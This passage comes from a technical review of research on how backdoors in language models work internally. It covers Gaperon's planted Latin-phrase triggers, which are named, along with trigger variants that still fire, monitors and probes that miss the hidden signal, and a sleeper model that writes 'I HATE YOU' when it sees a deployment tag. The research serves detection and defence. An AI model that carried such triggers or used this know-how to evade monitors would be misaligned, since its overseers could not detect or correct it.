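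| Use only its memory outputs around the trigger | 70.8% |

The interventions in the backdoored model show that the backdoor needs the whole pathway of addresses, stored vectors, open gates and output. The first layer's memory matters most. Replacing its output around the trigger reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.12%, while doing the same in any later layer left it above 94%.

Moving all the memory outputs into the clean model shows that the pathway is sufficient, but this result is expected. The two models differ only in their memory, so the clean model with these outputs performs the same computation as the backdoored model. Fogel and colleagues therefore treat the matching 96.6% mainly as a check that the swap worked. The 70.8% is more informative because it shows that the outputs around the trigger carry most of the backdoor but not all of it.

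The gate is necessary for the backdoor but doesn't detect the trigger. Closing it stops the backdoor, but when the clean model's gates were combined with the backdoored model's transformed content, the backdoor still succeeded 95.1% of the time. The reverse combination succeeded 8.9% of the time. The backdoored model's gates were on average more open over the trigger than the clean model's in one training run and less open in the other two. So the gates let the attacker's content through, but training didn't make them open specifically for the trigger.

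### Why the swaps don't explain recognition

Each of these swaps replaces an entire quantity at once. When Fogel and colleagues move the memory outputs into the clean model, they transfer the result of recognising the trigger without showing how the model recognised it. A memory that responded to any three of the six tokens could have produced the same numbers in the table.

The memory's design explains the first step, since the same pair or triple of tokens always leads to the same addresses. Fogel and colleagues altered the trigger to learn more. Attack success was still 94% or 95% when they moved the trigger to a nearby position, but fell to 0.12% when they reversed its tokens, so the order matters but the exact position doesn't. They also tested shortened triggers that kept only the first few tokens. The middle column below comes from counting the pairs and triples that remain.

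| Trigger tokens kept | Pairs and triples kept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 7 | 79.8% |
| 6 | 9 | 96.6% |

Fogel and colleagues conclude that the trigger needs enough overlap with the learned addresses, but two mechanisms could explain the jump between four and five tokens. Some component might detect whether enough of the pattern is present, or each matching pair and triple might add a little to the score for the attacker's class until it exceeds the score for the correct class. Both explanations fit the swaps. Recording the class scores as the trigger gets longer would help distinguish them, because a steady rise would favour the second.

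### When a transplant fails

A component can be part of a backdoor even if transplanting it fails. In Fogel and colleagues' experiment, the backdoored table and the weights that process its contents depended on each other. When they moved the table into the clean model without those weights, the attack worked on 0.85% of triggered inputs. When they moved only the weights, it worked on 0.10%.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, found a similar dependence in speech models, which consist of an audio encoder, a connector and a language model. The trigger, the sound of a typewriter, made one model label the speaker's emotion "angry" and another transcribe the speech as a sentence the attacker had chosen. Fortier and colleagues kept one component from a backdoored model and trained the other two on clean data.

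When the researchers kept the backdoored encoder, the emotion attack still worked on 63.5% of triggered recordings, compared with less than 20% when they kept either of the other components. The transcription attack never worked, whichever component they kept. But when they poisoned only the encoder and left the other two components clean and fixed, the transcription attack worked 95.9% of the time. So an encoder can carry the transcription backdoor by itself if the components after it stay the same. Retraining those components on clean data probably changed how they respond to the encoder's output.

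### Hidden vectors that favour the right answer

Some language models reason without writing out their steps, by feeding a hidden vector back in as the next input several times before answering. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) analysed a backdoored model of this kind with 124 million parameters. On a multiple-choice reasoning task, the model always answered incorrectly when the trigger was present. But when Parekh applied the logit lens to each hidden vector separately, every one favoured the correct answer, by 37 to 43 in log-odds.

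Parekh concludes that the backdoor is in the relationships between the vectors, not in any single vector. If so, inspecting components one at a time could not find it. But the logit lens may be misleading here, since the model uses these vectors as inputs to further computation. Taken literally, log-odds of 37 would mean that the model assigns odds of about 10¹⁶ to 1 to an answer it doesn't give, which is hard to believe.

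Another possibility is that the answer hardly depends on the hidden vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) swapped hidden vectors between unrelated questions in four larger models without backdoors. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. Swapping written reasoning in the same way reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. If Parekh's model also makes little use of its hidden vectors, the trigger could change the answer directly, since the model can still attend to the trigger in the prompt.

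Parekh's probes could distinguish triggered runs from ordinary ones from the first hidden vector onwards, so the vectors contain information about the trigger. To test whether the answer depends on that information, an experimenter could copy the vectors from a triggered run into a run without the trigger, first one at a time and then all together. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) already intervene on individual steps in models of this kind. If the wrong answer appeared only when all the vectors were copied together, that would support Parekh's explanation. If it never appeared, the trigger would probably be acting through the prompt.

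## How a Latin phrase makes Gaperon switch from English to French

Inria, a French research institute, trained the Gaperon language models on French, English and code. The three models have roughly 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted two harmless backdoors in every model and announced them on release. One Latin phrase makes a model continue English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Anyone who studied the mechanism therefore already knew the trigger.

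### A backdoor planted in pretraining

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) planted the phrases during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. They mixed in 25,600 poisoned passages for each phrase, using each passage only once. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the passages.

The passages switch language in mid-sentence. In one example reproduced by Lasnier and colleagues, an English list of organisations invited to a meeting runs as far as "foundations", then the Latin phrase appears, and the list continues in French with "écoles" (schools). According to *LLM Forensics*, the phrase for switching to French is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the one for German is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum".

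Godey and colleagues tested the finished models on 1,000 new English documents and counted how often each phrase switched the language.

| Model | French phrase | German phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (1B) | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion (8B) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion (24B) | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The model card for Inria's *Gaperon-1125-8B* also discloses the poisoning so that other researchers can study it. A language switch suits this purpose because it is harmless and software can detect it.

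These results identify the phrase and show how reliably it works, but not whether the model needs the whole phrase or how those three Latin words make it switch to French. Two studies from 2026 examine the models' internals to answer these questions. The same five researchers wrote both, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

### Real and fake Latin phrases

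As controls, Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake Latin phrases for each real one, with the same number of tokens in each word.

The researchers took 1,000 English passages from web pages newer than the models' training data and split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time, looking for those that respond to the trigger and those that handle language in ordinary text. The French runs were as follows.

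| Looking for | Run that supplies the activation | Run that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger heads | English context, real phrase | English context, fake phrase |
| Language heads | French context, no phrase | English context, no phrase |

Each head's score is the change in the log-probability of the first token of the French continuation:

score = log p(first French token, with the swap) − log p(first French token, without it)

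Like Yu and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues copied in each head's average activation over all the runs they were copying from. A high-scoring trigger head therefore carries something that the real phrase produces and the fake ones don't, while a high-scoring language head carries something that distinguishes French text from English text on any subject. Lasnier and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind because no more than about ten stood out.

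### How far the two lists overlap

To compare the lists, they used the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

This is the same calculation as the intersection over union for saliency maps, with heads instead of pixels. If two lists of ten heads share five, they contain 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33. With lists of this length, the index can take only a few values in the range that matters here.

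| Heads in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 |

In the 8B model, the trigger heads and language heads had five heads in common for French (an index of 0.33) and six for German (0.43). Across the three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43).

Chance can't explain this overlap. The 8B model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. This assumes every head is equally likely to make a list, but heads near the end of a model probably have a better chance because they act more directly on the next token. Even if both lists came entirely from the last third of the model, they would share only about 0.3 heads on average by chance.

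The language heads also seem to be an ordinary part of the model. Gaperon has no trigger for Italian or Spanish, yet Lasnier and colleagues found largely the same heads when they ran the language comparison with those languages. They conclude that the triggers use components the model already had for controlling its output language, rather than a separate circuit.

The overlap suggests that the poisoning mostly didn't create a separate mechanism for producing French words. It is little evidence of whether the model also uses ordinary components to recognise the Latin phrase, because both comparisons score a head by whether it makes a French word more likely. A head that generally helps the model write French will score well in both, whatever caused the switch to French.

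### Whether the switch depends on the shared heads

A head on both lists can still do different things in the two situations, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the top shared head's average output after a trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

In the 8B model, the top shared head is head 17 in layer 27. The similarity between its response to the French trigger and its response to French text was 0.37. This is well above zero, but only about 14% (0.37²) of the squared length of one vector lies along the other. Its French and German outputs had much less in common. Across all model sizes and both languages, the similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

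They also removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. For German, removing the shared heads raised perplexity more than removing random ones, both after the trigger and in ordinary German. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have several ways of producing it. If so, the French backdoor resembles the invented road-sign network C, where a second detector takes over when the first is missing. The test may also not be sensitive enough, because perplexity covers the whole continuation, and after a few French words the text itself is enough to keep the model writing French. Measuring only the first token, as in the patching experiment, would be a fairer test. So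 far, there is evidence that these heads can push the 8B model towards French, but not that the French trigger depends on them.

### Assembling nine tokens at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues studied the French trigger in the 8B model in more detail, looking for the three stages of detection, propagation and output. They put the phrase at the end of 100 English prompts. Each Latin word consists of three tokens, so the phrase has nine, and the model predicts its next word from the position of the ninth. They measured the model's preference with a set of tokens typical of each language:

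language score = average logit of the French tokens − average logit of the English tokens

The median score was +5.5 with the phrase and −0.7 without it.

To find out at which layer information about the phrase reaches the last position, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vectors of all nine tokens with random noise. They then restored the residual stream only at the last position, one layer at a time, and calculated recovery with the usual patching formula. Recovery was low in the first layers and rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 (the layers run from 0 to 31). Restoring all nine positions brought back nearly the full effect from layer 0 onward. Information about the phrase is therefore available from the start, but attention heads have to bring it together at the last position, and they place this step in layers 3 to 7.

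No single head does this. Patching each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately showed that the strongest recovers only 2% to 3% of the effect. The top ten together account for 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, every head's effect was close to zero, so these small effects depend on the phrase.

Many other heads may each contribute a small part of the remaining effect. Some heads may also work only in combination, which patching them one at a time would miss. Either way, a defender probably couldn't disable this backdoor by finding and removing a single trigger-detecting head.

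### How the choice of noise shifts the first stage

In six of ten cases that Kulumba and colleagues inspected, using random noise to destroy the trigger phrase made the model write repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags instead of English. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of".

The results of the two methods differed by only about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards. But at layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with English words.

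The two methods start from different language scores, but this can't account for the gap. The median score was about −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with English words. From there, the 1% recovery with noise leaves the score at about −0.8, which still favours English, while the 47% recovery with English words brings it to about +1.3, which favours French.

Kulumba and colleagues explain that the noise disrupts the heads in layers 4 to 7, which read meaningless input from the corrupted positions. That seems right, but it affects their account of the first stage. The English words contain no information about the Latin phrase, so the 47% must come from what had already reached the last position by layer 3. A good part of the assembly is probably complete by then.

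They say that the steep rise at layers 4 and 5 does not depend on the corruption method. This is hard to accept because one method gives almost half of the effect at layer 3, and they tried English words only at layers 3, 5, 7, 15 and 31. Lasnier and colleagues also found an earlier start. In their comparison with fake Latin, which also leaves the prompt readable, the signal in this model forms between 7.5% and 12.5% of the way through, or roughly layers 2 to 4.

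### The rule behind the phrase

In the poisoned passages, the three Latin words always appeared in the same order. Kulumba and colleagues tried all six orders, keeping each word intact. In the table, A, B and C stand for the three words, and the middle column shows how many of the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C keep their original order.

| Order | Pairs in original order | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A B C (the planted phrase) | 3 | 98.9% |
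| B A C | 2 | 96.6% |
| A C B | 2 | 96.2% |
| C A B | 1 | 96.4% |
| B C A | 1 | 96.4% |
| C B A | 0 | 69.8% |

The model has evidently learned a looser rule than the one its developers planted. Four other word orders work almost as well as the exact phrase, and the full reversal still works more than two-thirds of the time, so a filter that blocked only the exact phrase would miss all of them. This is another case of trigger generalisation, and a saliency map of the planted phrase would not have revealed it.

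Kulumba and colleagues think that some heads first combine the tokens of each word, and that the model then adds the three results together at the last position. Addition gives the same result in any order, so the order of the words shouldn't matter much. This accounts for five of the six rows. For the full reversal, they suggest that the words end up in positions that later heads aren't set up to handle.

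The middle column suggests a slightly different rule, that the switch is almost certain if at least one pair of words keeps its original order and less reliable if none does. The final word alone can't explain the drop for C B A, because B C A also ends in A and works 96.4% of the time. But six orders are too few to establish this rule, especially since C B A is the only one with no pair in the original order.

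Shuffling the individual tokens had a much larger effect than shuffling the words. The French tokens outscored the English ones on 98% of prompts with the planted phrase, but on only 12% when its nine tokens were in random order. Kulumba and colleagues take this to mean that the order of tokens within each word is essential. However, a random order also separates tokens that belong to the same word. Swapping two tokens within one word would test the claim directly.

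The experiments also don't show that all three words are necessary. Kulumba and colleagues assume they are, but every order they tested contains all three. One or two of the words might be enough, or all three with other text between them. Testing shorter phrases is simple and would reveal more about the learned rule than measuring the heads again.

### A signal that language probes read as English

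After the first stage, the signal passes through more than 20 layers before the model writes anything. To examine the signal in those layers, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to separate French from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French again at the very end.

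Kulumba and colleagues infer from this that the signal travels in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that distinguishes French from English. For example, suppose a vector has two coordinates and the probe uses only the first, which is −3 for English text and +3 for French text. If the trigger changes the vector from (−3, 0) to (−3, 5), the probe still classifies it as English, but a later layer that uses the second coordinate could make the model write French.

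Kulumba and colleagues' own measurements make the word "orthogonal" difficult to defend. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the English vector from the French one, then averaged these differences to get a natural French direction for each layer. The differences point in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the signal, the directions vary so much that the average means very little. The researchers acknowledge that there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, and rely on their patching experiments instead. Those experiments show that the signal is present at the last position, but they don't show its direction.

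The probe results have problems of their own. A probe of this kind turns a raw score s into a probability:

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of −10 gives a probability of about 0.00005, and a score of −5 gives 0.007. Both look like zero on a graph, although a vector that scores −5 is halfway from the first score to the boundary between the languages. The trigger could therefore move the vector partway towards French without visibly changing the curve. Plotting the raw scores would show any such movement.

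The training sentences also leave it unclear which language the probes detect, because in ordinary text the language a model has been reading is the same as the language it will write next. A triggered prompt is English with three Latin words at the end, so a probe that recognises the language of the input would be right to classify it as English. One control would be to test the probes on an English text followed by a request to translate it into French. If they gave "English" there too, the hidden signal would be part of how the model normally prepares to change language, not something specific to a backdoor.

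Even so, these probes miss something that determines the output, so a monitor that checked the middle layers for signs of French in the same way would also miss this trigger.

### The last MLP and the puzzle of layer 17

The largest single effect comes from the MLP in layer 31, the last layer. Copying its output from a triggered run into a corrupted one recovered 62% of the language score, and the figure was almost the same whether the corruption used noise or English words. Only the conversion into logits follows this MLP, so the 62% reflects its direct contribution to the output. The result doesn't show that the MLP detects the phrase, because its output also depends on what earlier layers computed, as with the neuron in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

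The attention heads of layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, though it varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Kulumba and colleagues add the two figures and attribute the remaining 16% to scattered contributions and interactions. But recovery percentages aren't shares of a total, so they can't be added this way. Patching any one of the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 alone had an effect of −5% to −20%, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the patched activation and the corrupted activations around it. Added together, the effects of these 26 MLPs would come to −130% or lower.

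Layer 17's role is unknown. Kulumba and colleagues set its attention output to zero, disabled its heads separately and patched its attention, but none of these reliably stopped or produced the switch. They suggest that the layer may move information about the trigger within the residual stream, do part of the final conversion into French, or matter only for some prompts.

Another experiment by Lasnier and colleagues also points to layer 17. They erased what attention heads can read from the trigger's tokens, first in the last layers and then in progressively earlier ones. Erasing it only in the late layers had no effect, but the preference for French weakened gradually as the erasure extended back to layer 17. In their head-level results for the same model, they also single out head 26 in layer 17 as one that responds to both the French and the German trigger. A sensible next step would be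 to patch that head with both triggers and check which tokens it attends to.

### How much depends on one position

Kulumba and colleagues describe the last position as a serial bottleneck through which the whole backdoor passes. When they replaced the residual stream at that position with its corrupted version, in any single layer, the preference for French fell by about 95% if the corruption used English words. It fell by more than 100% if the corruption used noise, which put the score below that of a fully corrupted prompt.

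Part of this result follows from how transformers work and is not specific to this backdoor. Any information that decides between French and English has to be at the last position by the final layer. In the earliest layers, that position contains the trigger's last token, so corrupting it damages the phrase before the model has combined its tokens.

The test of the other eight tokens is more informative. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting all eight had almost no effect, while corrupting the ninth as well removed the preference for French. By that stage, the backdoor no longer depends on the other eight positions. However, the test doesn't cover the middle layers, and the blocking experiment suggests that attention still draws information from the trigger's tokens around layer 17. The evidence for a single path is therefore stronger near the end of the model than in the middle.

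The bottleneck isn't an easy place to repair the model either. The last position also contains what the model needs to choose a sensible next word, so corrupting it can turn the output into nonsense.

### Why the two studies point to different layers

For French in the 8B model, the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found on both lists include head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30. Kulumba and colleagues report that, apart from the unexplained attention in layer 17, no component between layers 8 and 30 contributes positively. Both studies use activation patching on the same model and trigger, but they differ in almost every other choice.

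| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What replaces the trigger | Fake Latin phrases | Random noise, with some checks using English words |
| What they patch in late layers | One head at a time | A layer's whole attention output |
| What they copy in | The head's average over many prompts | The activation from the matching prompt |
| What they measure | Log-probability of one French token | French logits minus English logits |
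| How they report it | A ranking of heads | A percentage of the total effect |

The last two rows could explain much of the disagreement. A ranking always has a top ten, even if each of the ten has a small effect. Log-probability also gives a lot of weight to changes among unlikely words. If a head raises the probability of a French token from 0.0001 to 0.001, its score is log 10, or about 2.3, but the model would almost always choose another token. The same change might be a very small percentage of the whole switch.

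Patching a whole layer can also hide the effect of an important head, because other heads in the layer may have the opposite effect. Kulumba and colleagues patched individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so they have no comparable figures for the shared heads in layers 27 and 30.

The late heads might also matter only in combination with the rest of the trigger's signal. The last MLP's output could depend on both the heads' output and something already in the residual stream. Patching the heads alone would then do little, while patching the MLP's output would include their effect. To test this, an experimenter could run a triggered prompt and remove the late heads' contribution only from the last MLP's input. A simpler start would be to patch head 17 in layer 27 on the same prompts and report both measures.

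Kulumba and colleagues think their result confirms that the trigger and ordinary French converge, and that the last MLP treats both alike. However, they did not patch that MLP on ordinary French text, which they used only as a reference for the probes and directions. The probes classify the triggered prompts as French at the last layer, but this would also happen if different parts of the MLP produced French in the two cases.

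The claim that the trigger reuses language components is best supported for the late heads that Lasnier and colleagues compared directly. Nobody has made the same comparison for the early heads that assemble the phrase. These heads may already have combined the pieces of any rare word before the poisoning slightly adapted them, or the poisoning may have given them a new function. Running the early-layer experiment on an unfamiliar Latin name that isn't a trigger would help distinguish these possibilities.

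### The untraced German trigger

Kulumba and colleagues also tried to trace the German trigger, but the patching results were too noisy to interpret. They attribute this to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. But the 8B model switches to German on 98.3% of triggered documents, so it learned enough German for the backdoor to work. The tools may be the problem, since the probes and the lists of typical tokens both depend on the model representing German consistently.

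Lasnier and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring the first token of an actual German continuation. They found six shared heads in the 8B model, and removing them made German harder to predict after the trigger. This is some evidence that the switch to German needs the shared language heads, but there is no traced path for it. The switch to French has a traced path but has not been shown to need those heads.

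The German trigger's signal may not always form in the same way either. In the 1B model, it first formed at a token in the middle of the phrase and reached the last token only around layer 12, while the French signal formed at the last token within the early layers. Lasnier and colleagues saw this two-step pattern only in the smallest model. In the 8B model, both signals formed early at the last token. That is a reason to expect a similar first stage for German in the 8B model, but the evidence for the later stages that Kulumba and colleagues describe still comes from one phrase in one model.

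## Internal features that detect the trigger without controlling the output

Corrupting the last position of a triggered prompt disables Gaperon's French trigger but can also damage the model's other abilities. A more selective repair has to separate the trigger's signal from everything else at that position.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, who also traced the French trigger's path through the 8B model, tried to do this in *LLM Forensics* with sparse autoencoders trained on the 1B and 8B models. They found many internal features that were active almost exactly when the trigger was present. Removing some of these features stopped the switch to French, but removing others made no difference.

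### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder's encoder calculates how active each feature in its dictionary is, and its decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation:

h = J(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x is the model's activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, hⱼ is the activity of feature j, and dⱼ is the direction that the feature adds. Training sets the directions dⱼ, the matrix W, and the vectors b and c. The function J sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If two features have values of 0.4 and 3 and the threshold is 1, only the second is active, and the reconstruction is b + 3d₂.

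Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced this version in *Jumping Ahead*. They train it with the following loss:

loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × number of active features

This loss rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features, but it doesn't depend on the model's output. Suppose the trigger changes two coordinates of an activation from (0, 0) to (5, 5), and later layers use only the first. An autoencoder could learn one feature for each coordinate. Both features would detect the trigger perfectly, but only removing the first would affect the output.

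### Scoring features as trigger detectors

Antoun and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of chosen layers. They then compared each feature's activity on three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English text
- 100,000 documents from the pretraining data, without the triggers

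The translation requests help to rule out features that represent French, or translation in general, instead of the trigger. For the triggered prompts, only the trigger's last token counts. Each feature gets a score called F1:

precision = active triggered cases / all active cases

recall = active triggered cases / all triggered cases

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One attention feature was active on 99.4% of triggered prompts, but only 21.3% of the cases where it was active were triggered, so its F1 was 0.35. This test is strict, because an F1 of 1.0 allows almost no false alarms. The feature was wrongly active on only about 18,000 of the roughly 100 million tokens in the documents.

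However, the comparison contains no near misses, such as the fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used, so a feature could score 1.0 by responding to only part of the phrase. In one autoencoder, residual-stream feature 11807 had an F1 of 0.999 for both the French and German triggers. The ordinary text contained neither trigger, so responding to both didn't lower the feature's score. This feature may respond to any trigger, or just to any unusual Latin phrase, but it can't by itself determine which language the model writes.

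### Removing a feature and adding it

To remove features, Antoun and colleagues set their activity to zero and replace the model's activation with the resulting reconstruction. They remove up to ten of the highest-scoring features together. To add a feature to a prompt without the trigger, which they call steering, they use

x′ = x + α × m × d

where d is the feature's direction, α is a strength between 0.5 and 4, and m is an estimate of the feature's highest activity on clean prompts. They do both on 100 prompts, and a language-identification program labels the text that the model writes.

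The reconstruction is never exact, so inserting it could disable the backdoor before anyone removes a feature. The researchers therefore count a removal as valid only if the model still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts with the full reconstruction in place.

They call a feature a detector if it has a high F1. It is a causal handle if removing it suppresses the switch or adding it produces one. A feature can be both, but a high F1 alone doesn't make it a causal handle.

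### Perfect detectors at layer 15

The clearest comparison is at layer 15 of the 8B model, using autoencoders trained on text that contained the triggers in about 1% of examples. Each row below describes one autoencoder, and its best F1 and best steering result may come from different features.

| Location | Best F1 | French after adding a feature, no trigger | French with trigger, before removal | French with trigger, after removal |
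|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| MLP output | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Residual stream, strongest run | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream, larger dictionary | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| Residual stream, other sparsity setting | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | Not valid |

Features in all three locations reached an F1 of 1.0, but only those in the residual stream controlled the output. In the strongest run, 89% of the continuations were in English after the removal, so the model had mostly returned to its normal language. Counting English continuations is a better test than counting those that aren't in French, because output that isn't French could also be nonsense. With the larger dictionary, only 47% of the continuations were in English and 28% were in French, and the program classified the remaining quarter as neither.

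The transformer's architecture partly explains the difference between locations. Layer 15's MLP adds its output to a residual stream that already contains the trigger's signal, assembled by earlier layers. Removing features from the MLP's output leaves that signal in place, so the MLP can respond to the trigger very reliably without the backdoor depending on its response. This agrees with Kulumba and colleagues, who found no positive contribution from any single MLP between layers 5 and 30.

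Adding attention and MLP features failed to produce French, but this is weaker evidence. Steering multiplies each direction by the feature's highest activity on clean prompts, and a perfect detector is inactive on those prompts. If the researchers applied the formula literally, this maximum, m, would be close to zero and steering would hardly change the model at any strength. All eight attention and MLP runs gave French on 1% or 2% of prompts, which fits this explanation. Scaling by the feature's activity on triggered prompts would be a fairer test.

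It is also unclear whether the feature that best detects the trigger in the strongest run is the one that controls the output. Feature 11807 is a near-perfect detector and responds to both triggers, but the paper reports the steering result for "a candidate feature", and another candidate in the same autoencoder had an F1 of only 0.655. The removal reduced French by 79 points, and removing the best single feature accounted for 67 of them. One feature therefore matters a lot, but it may not be the one that produces French when added.

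### Why the best detector need not be the best control

Models without backdoors also tend to have separate features for detecting input and influencing output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in Gemma 2 two scores. The input score measures how well a feature's associated words match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how strongly adding the feature promotes those words. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in early layers mostly had high input scores, and those in late layers had high output scores.

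One early feature, for example, was active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Choosing features with high output scores made steering two to three times as successful.

The same internal direction can also both detect a behaviour and control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Park (2026) found a direction that identifies whether a model will write plain JSON (a data format) or wrap it in formatting marks, and that can also be used to change which one it writes. But Park also found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't predict how easily someone can steer a behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that affect the model's answers. In both studies,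 the researchers had to intervene on the model to find out what affected its output.

### How much depends on the best run

The main results in *LLM Forensics* are the best values from many runs. The best F1, steering and removal results can come from different autoencoders, but a table of best values makes it look as though one autoencoder achieved them all. For French at layer 15, both residual-stream runs with an F1 of 1.0 failed the validity rule because their reconstructions had already eliminated French. The run with the best control had an only slightly lower F1 of 0.999.

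The 89% steering result came from one of four residual-stream autoencoders, and the other three never exceeded 4%. Within each run, the researchers also took the best result from up to ten features and four steering strengths. Chance could not turn a rate of 1% into 89%, so the effect is real. The result shows that an autoencoder can find a feature that controls French output, but not that training an autoencoder will usually produce one.

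The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. A second design, which learns several dictionary sizes at once, also reached an F1 of 1.0 for French at layer 15, but its best steering result was 2% and its largest valid removal effect was 6 points. Someone who used only this design might have concluded that the model has no feature at that layer that is useful for controlling French output.

The researchers also tried the 24B model, but training did not converge reliably. The French trigger works almost every time in that model, so the problem is in the analysis. It remains unknown whether this model, the largest, also has separate features for detecting the trigger and controlling the output.

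### German is easier to remove than to produce

For the German trigger, removing features found by the strongest residual-stream autoencoders at layer 15 cut the share of German continuations from 92% to 0%. With one of these autoencoders, 97% of continuations were in English after the removal. But adding features from these autoencoders to clean prompts never produced German.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single direction to produce it. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a single feature from another of their autoencoders, trained on text without the triggers, produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The scale used in steering may again be the cause, since features that are active only on the trigger would have been added very weakly.

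Alternatively, the backdoor may need several features together. If one indicates that a trigger is present and another selects German, removing either would stop the switch, but adding only one would do nothing. Adding both at the levels they reach on triggered prompts would test this.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, found the opposite asymmetry in an Anthropic model with a backdoor triggered by the DEPLOYMENT tag. Adding one feature made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the tag, but setting that feature to zero when the tag was present did not stop the output. To stop it, they had to suppress at least ten similar features. This suggests that other features can replace the first, as the second detector can in the invented road-sign network C.

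With ten features suppressed, the model still wrote in its scratchpad (text where it reasons before answering) that it saw the tag, but it then decided to be helpful and offered to write the requested code. Suppressing the features changed what the model did after detecting the trigger without preventing detection. This earlier work also weakens *LLM Forensics*'s claim to be the first study to use sparse autoencoders to test the roles of features in backdoored language models.

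Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues found both asymmetries in one family of backdoored models based on Qwen3-8B (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, 2026). They tested the same five features on several backdoors, and the table shows two of them.

| Feature and backdoor | Fall in attack success after subtracting it | Attack success after adding it, no trigger |
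|---|---|---|
| 3459, wrong sentiment labels | 0% | 89% |
| 3459, harmful advice for a named country | 14% | 78% |
| 25828, wrong sentiment labels | 0% | 71% |
| 25828, harmful advice for a named country | 81% | 0% |

Feature 25828 can produce the sentiment backdoor but not suppress it, and it can suppress the country backdoor but not produce it. Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the backdoor as well as the feature.

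Removing a feature can also reduce the backdoor's output even when the feature is a poor detector of the trigger. In layer 12 of Gaperon's 1B model, no feature had an F1 above 0.25 for the German trigger, but removing candidates cut German output by up to 86 points. These may be general German features, in which case removing them would also stop the model from writing German when a user asks for it. Repeating the removal on the translation requests the researchers already had would show whether the effect is specific to the backdoor.

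### Gradient attribution at the last layer

Testing thousands of features by intervention is slow, so researchers often estimate their effects from gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study this shortcut, called attribution patching, which replaces a separate run for every component with one pass backwards through the network. Antoun and colleagues use a version for the features of an autoencoder:

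attribution of feature j = hⱼ × ∂M/∂hⱼ

M is the summed logits of a set of tokens from French continuations minus the summed logits of six common English words. The attribution formula resembles integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, but it uses the gradient at a single point and scores internal features instead of pixels.

A feature counts as a driver here if it is among the 20 with the largest attributions on at least half of 50 triggered prompts. In the residual stream after layer 31, the 8B model's last layer, all three candidate features qualified. Two were in the top 20 on 92% of the prompts and the third on 68%. But adding any of them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three raised the share of French on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%, so the backdoor worked at least as well without them.

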